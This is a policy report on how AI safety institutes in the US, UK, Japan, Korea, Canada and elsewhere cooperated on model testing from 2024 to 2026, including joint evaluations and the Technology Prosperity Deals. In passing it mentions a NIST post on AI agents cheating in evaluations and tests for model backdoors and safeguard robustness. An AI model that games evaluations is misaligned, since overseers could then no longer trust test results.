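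All three scores are valid, but they measure different things. The American score is closer to the best the model can do with skilled help, which matters if the concern is misuse by a determined expert. The British score may be closer to what an ordinary user would get. The Network suggested reporting a range of scores from different set-ups, which is sensible, though less convenient for ministers who want a single number. The exercise could not show which American change helped most, because the team changed the instructions and the reasoning together.

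Only the US institute ran the test in 14 languages. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages with little training material, such as Yoruba and Swahili. Part of the gap may have come from the test itself, because the US institute supplied the worked reasoning in English for every language. At a virtual roundtable, the members discussed working with native speakers to make later tests fairer. A small institute that can add little computing power can still supply those speakers, which is perhaps the best argument for a wide membership.

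The pilot also matches the joint test promised in the US–UK memorandum, since Llama was publicly accessible and both institutes tested it within eight months of the signing.

### The American and British tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The US and UK institutes did more ambitious work together. In late 2024 they tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published joint reports on 19 November and 18 December. Both companies had agreed that August to give the US institute early access to new models, so the access came from the developers and does not show that one institute could give the other access to a model.

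The institutes examined both models' abilities in biology, cybersecurity, and software and AI development. Each institute ran its own tests, and they compared the results with those of earlier models. They also studied how well developers' safeguards withstand misuse, in the Claude evaluation and in later work.

In one American test, Claude had to improve the quality or speed of a machine-learning model. On a scale where zero meant no improvement and 100% meant the best that humans had achieved, it averaged 57%, against 48% for the best earlier model. In the British software engineering tests, it succeeded 66% of the time, against 64% for the best earlier model. The clearest gain for o1 was in cybersecurity, where it solved 45% of the 40 public challenges that the US institute gave it, compared with 35% for the best earlier model.

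These numbers are now only of historical interest, and they were rough even when they were published. The institutes had limited time and warned that the models might do better with more effort, which fits what the pilot had shown about prompts. The two reports are still stronger evidence of a partnership than anything the US institute published with another country, because the institutes worked on unreleased models, kept to a commercial launch schedule and published the findings under both names.

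### Later Network tests

The American hosts of the San Francisco meeting had described the pilot as preparation for broader joint tests before the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The next test took place, apparently without the Americans. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists every member of the Network except the United States, with Singapore, Japan and the UK as leaders and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea as the other participants.

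According to slides from the Korea AI Safety Institute, the participants tested two models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages. Automated scoring was the main difficulty. The scores at first looked fairly similar across languages, but human experts who checked them found discrepancies, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The Korean slides also list imperfect translation and subjective marking as problems. The test followed directly from the American finding on languages in the pilot, so the US institute's work had some influence even after it stopped appearing among the participants.

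The Korean slides list the United States among the four leaders of the Network's testing work in November 2024 and mention the change of American administration among later developments, but they do not connect the two. Still, the Paris exercise came only three weeks after President Trump took office, and the new administration may not yet have decided what the institute should do.

That explanation is less convincing for the third test, which the members published in July 2025. It covered AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks with software tools. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists the test's subjects as leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The same three countries led the test. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* names nine participants, and the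 United States is again not among them.

The one piece of contrary evidence is the Japan AI Safety Institute's notice of the second and third tests, which put the number of participating countries at ten. That number would have to include the United States if it counted the EU as a country. But the notice does not name the countries, and the figure may well be the size of the whole Network, so the lists of names are better evidence. American staff could have commented on plans or drafts without appearing on a list, but there is no public sign that the US institute tested a model in either exercise.

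The same seems true of 2026. The Singapore AI Safety Institute names separate projects with Japan on translating safety benchmarks, with Canada on whether AI models grade answers consistently across languages, and with South Korea on data leaks by agents, but none with the United States.

The US and Canadian institutes do not appear together as testers in any of these exercises. Canada's institute opened in the month the pilot ended, and by the time Canada took part in a Network test, the United States was no longer participating.

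## How the Technology Prosperity Deals changed the partnerships

In September and October 2025, the Trump administration signed Technology Prosperity Deals with the UK, Japan and South Korea. These broad memoranda on science and technology each include a few lines on the US institute and its counterpart. The institutes are still supposed to work together on AI, but the stated aim is now mainly to promote innovation and wider use, whereas the 2024 texts were about safety. Over the following year, the US institute lost two directors and took a new name, and the White House gained more control over its work.

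### What the Japanese memorandum asks of the institutes

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Kimi Onoda, then Japan's science and technology minister, signed the Japanese deal in Tokyo on 28 October 2025. The Japanese Cabinet Office's *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* lists eight areas of cooperation on AI, from semiconductors to children's education. One is "advancing and refocusing the partnership" between the Japanese and US institutes.

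The institutes' new shared mission is to promote AI innovation by fostering a "secure and trustworthy AI ecosystem". They are to work towards best practices in metrology (the science of measurement) and in developing industry standards. They are also to improve understanding of advanced models and of AI applications in particular sectors, "to drive continued AI adoption".

Much of this resembles the 2024 fact sheet with Japan, which already covered standards, methods and evaluations for AI safety, all related to metrology. The institutes could work on measurement problems, such as the mismatched maths scores in the Network's pilot test, just as well under the new memorandum. But the memorandum has a different purpose, and in its part on AI the word "safety" appears only in the Japanese institute's name.

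The purpose affects what the institutes would measure. A hospital considering diagnostic software wants to know how often it is wrong, while a government worried about misuse wants to know whether a model could help someone make a weapon. The reference to particular sectors suggests more work on reliability. The institutes could also test for misuse, since they are still expected to study advanced models.

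Another of the eight areas is promoting AI exports across the "full stack", from hardware and models to applications. The list of exports includes "related standards", presumably because if a third country adopts a standard that American and Japanese officials helped to write, American and Japanese products will probably already meet it. The institutes have no stated role in exports, but their work on standards could help.

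The White House made the connection more openly. Its announcement, *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea*, said that the Japanese deal would advance American interests through coordinated exports, and only then mentioned the institutes. It described their partnership as refocused on "metrology and standards innovation" and left out the study of advanced models. Someone who read only the announcement would think the institutes had agreed to do less than they had.

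Japan and the United States also intend to promote mutual understanding of their AI guidelines and to harmonise practices where they can. This seems to continue the framework comparison that NIST and the Japanese institute made in 2024, though the memorandum doesn't assign the task to either institute.

### The South Korean and British versions

Kratsios signed the South Korean deal with the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon. The Office of the Federal Register's *Joint Statement on a Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the date as 29 October. According to Digital Watch's *Alliance science pact lifts US–Korea cooperation on AI, quantum, 6G, and space*, the deal provides for the two institutes to work together on metrology and standards. It also covers AI exports and, unlike the AI part of the Japanese memorandum, "safety standards".

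The White House again called this "refocusing" the partnership between the institutes, but they had done little bilateral work to refocus, having worked together mainly as members of the Network. The deal was probably a step forward for South Korea because it gave the institutes a written bilateral task.

Trump and the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, had signed the first deal on 18 September. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* and the UK refers to "advancing" the partnership between the institutes, but not "refocusing" it. The White House's press release, *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025), claims that the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership. The British may have seen no need for refocusing because they had already renamed their own institute the AI Security Institute.

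Under the British text, the institutes share a mission to promote "secure AI innovation". Their tasks are similar to those in the Japanese memorandum, but they are to study the capabilities of the most advanced models, with no mention of particular sectors. They are also to exchange talent, which the Japanese memorandum does not provide for. The wording on exchanges is a little firmer than in 2024, when the institutes intended only to "explore" exchanges of staff.

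The 2025 memorandum does not mention the joint test or broad information sharing included in the 2024 memorandum. The two governments did not necessarily drop them, since the new memorandum is not intended to affect any existing agreement.

The Seoul Statement of 2024, as published by South Korea's presidential office, listed "the monitoring of AI harms and safety incidents" among the possible steps for cooperation. The British and Japanese memoranda also give the institutes no similar task.

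| Partner | What the institutes had to do under the 2024 texts | What they have to do under the 2025 deal | Latest known position of the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Develop a shared approach to evaluations; run a joint test; share information; explore staff exchanges | Work on metrology and standards; study the most advanced models; exchange talent | Suspended in December 2025; talks resumed by February 2026, but revival only partial in October |
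| Japan | Collaborate on standards, methods and evaluations for AI safety | Work on metrology and standards; study advanced models and uses in particular sectors | Ministers reviewed progress in October 2026 |
| South Korea | Nothing specific | Work on metrology and standards | Governments agreed in February 2026 to set up a working group |

### Whether the deals bind anyone, and where they stand

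None of the three deals is legally binding or commits any money. Cole Donovan, a former White House and State Department official, told McKenzie (2025, *US Signs Tech Deals with Japan and South Korea*) that the Japanese and Korean deals are not formal international agreements. He thought they could lead to significant collaboration with enough support, but that tangible results might take years.

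Either side can end the British or the Japanese deal by giving notice, which takes effect after 180 days unless the two governments agree on another date. The Japanese memorandum took effect when it was signed, but the British one was to take effect only "alongside substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, a separate trade agreement from May 2025.

In mid-December 2025 the United States suspended the British deal. Officials said Washington wanted trade concessions outside the technology partnership, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025). Kratsios wrote on X that the UK would first have to make "substantial progress" in the trade talks, according to AJ Bell's *US suspends implementation of UK tech cooperation deal*.

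The disputes listed in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) were over British restrictions on American farm products, online safety rules and a 2% tax on the British revenues of large digital companies, and none involved testing AI models. Talks had restarted by February 2026, but in late October Kirkwood still described the deal's revival as partial, with no agreement on the tax or online safety.

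The British deal is also the only one known to have a timetable for review. Ministers are to set up a working group within six months of the deal taking effect and assess progress every year. If the deal has never formally taken effect, those deadlines have not begun to run. The institutes can presumably keep working together under the 2024 memorandum, whose published summary does not link it to trade.

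The Japanese deal has fared better. Kratsios met Onoda's successor, Toshiharu Furukawa, in Kyoto on 4 October 2026 to review the deal's first year, according to IANS's *US, Japan deepen technology partnership* (2026). In a joint statement, the two governments promised more dialogue on AI, which they called "super intelligence", and said they would work towards best practices for industry standards. The wording is close to that of the institutes' clause, but it reaffirms the intention without reporting a result.

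Larger sums have gone to other parts of the relationship. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* describes a project between the department and two Japanese ministries. The institutes do not run this project, which is part of Trump's Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in science.

South Korea and the United States agreed in February 2026 to launch a working group to implement their deal (MLex, *South Korea, US form working group to implement AI, tech deal*, 2026). The group's subjects include AI, but the two countries agreed to form it four months after signing the deal, which suggests that practical work had barely begun.

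When the White House announced the Japanese and Korean deals, it mentioned the British one as their predecessor but did not mention Singapore or Canada. Either of those two may have signed a similar deal later. Singapore completed its second framework comparison with NIST in 2025, after the change of administration, so technical work at that level did not need a new deal.

"We reject global governance of AI innovation," Kratsios said in Japan, adding that the United States wanted bilateral agreements instead, McKenzie reported. The United States nevertheless stayed in the Network, which has no governing authority.

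### The changes at the US institute

Lutnick removed the word "safety" from the US institute's name in June 2025, but much of its current mission would have fitted the old name. NIST says the mission includes testing models for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and assessing adversaries' AI systems, including for hidden backdoors.

Its international duties are harder to reconcile with a partnership. The institute is to represent American interests abroad by guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and to help ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. A British or Japanese official who works with it on a shared standard is therefore dealing with a body instructed to ensure that the American version wins. Countries with competing interests often write standards together, so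 cooperation is still possible, but partners have more reason to check whose interests a proposal serves.

The regulatory duty could be awkward for partners with rules that Washington dislikes. The Korean deal already includes work to "reduce operational burdens" on technology companies and digital platforms, though the White House did not give that task to the institute. The EU's AI Office is in the most difficult position because it is itself a regulator.

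On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order directing the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to set up a classified process for assessing the cyber capabilities of advanced models. The director of the National Security Agency decides when to share those assessments with developers and researchers. A week later, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in the US institute.

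On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, citing reports that the institute had been told to stop publishing its findings on advanced models (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Budd supported the National Security Agency's new role but asked that the institute's research be public "to the extent possible". He argued that openness helped other researchers and had alerted American businesses to security flaws in Chinese models.

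The institute also had trouble keeping a director. The administration fired one in April 2026 after only days in the job. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). A Commerce Department official said that Fall's appointment had always been interim. Officials expected to name a successor within weeks but had not done so by November.

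In October, after the institute had taken its third name, Reuters relayed a report by the news site The Information that three of the institute's senior officials would move to the White House. They would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, whom Lutnick had reportedly invited about six months earlier to co-manage the institute. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

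An Associated Press investigation published on 8 November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), found that the institute had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices.

Critics told the Associated Press they feared the administration might soften or suppress findings, including on cybersecurity and biological weapons, to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do this work. There is no public example of the White House changing a test result, but without published results, such a change would be hard for outsiders to spot.

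Others thought being closer to the president could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. It would benefit from both, given its small budget and weak legal basis. The request for more funding in fiscal 2027 gives this view some support, but Congress may not approve it, and the institute could still lose its independence even if it receives more money.

The new arrangement may help foreign partners get joint projects approved quickly, because Kratsios negotiates the technology deals and now reportedly helps to manage the institute. But he could also stop a project quickly. When the administration suspended the British deal, it showed that it will hold up technical cooperation to gain leverage on trade, and a partner might reasonably expect it to treat the institute's work the same way.

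The halt in publication was less complete than it sounds. NIST's website still carries a post from the institute on how AI agents cheat in evaluations and an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, a week after *The Wall Street Journal*'s report. The White House may have been more willing to allow findings on Chinese models, or the institute may have stopped publishing later in the summer. Members of Congress began asking about the missing reports in August, according to the Associated Press.

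Such a halt makes it difficult to produce more joint reports like those the US and UK institutes published on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The institute might still share its findings privately with partners, but outsiders would not be able to tell.

### Whom the partners signed with in 2025 and 2026

Canada made three agreements with other governments in 2026. The first is the *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026), which Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published on 5 March. Cooperation may include staff exchanges, joint research on AI-generated content, and joint testing tools. The memorandum is not binding, provides no money and does not authorise sharing classified information.

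It is no stronger than the American deals in these respects, but the two governments agreed to name responsible officials within 30 days and to draw up a workplan within 180 days. None of the American texts sets a comparable deadline for the institutes to plan joint work.

The Canadian and Korean institutes followed with a memorandum, which Canada NewsWire's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026) announced on 8 July. They plan to exchange information about risks and evaluations, support common standards and consult regularly. Some of the memorandum's wording is almost identical to the Australian text, so Canadian officials seem to have a template for these agreements.

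Canada and the UK renewed their partnership on 13 October. According to the UK Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they will work on compatible security standards and hold regular exchanges on the abilities and risks of advanced models. They will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Unlike the 2024 announcement, the renewal doesn't mention the US institute. But it provides for sharing sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States, so the Americans may still see some of the results.

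None of the three announcements cites the changes in Washington as a reason. Canada's partnership with the UK predated those changes, and a young institute would look for partners anyway.

Japan and South Korea also made agreements with American companies. On 29 October 2025, the day after the Technology Prosperity Deal, the Japanese institute signed a memorandum with Anthropic. Japan AISI's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025) describes it as an agreement to exchange information and best practices on how companies can evaluate the abilities, limitations and risks of their models. The two texts must have been prepared at the same time, so the agreement with Anthropic is very unlikely to have been a reaction to the deal.

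The Korean institute signed a memorandum with OpenAI in June 2026 (IANS, *S. Korea 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI*, 2026). The two plan to develop a safety assessment that accounts for the Korean language and society. OpenAI already had agreements with the American, British and Japanese institutes.

Such agreements let an institute deal directly with a developer instead of relying on what the Americans can pass on. They do not necessarily give it early access to models. The Japanese institute's summary of its agreement with Anthropic, for example, covers methods and information but does not mention testing models before release.
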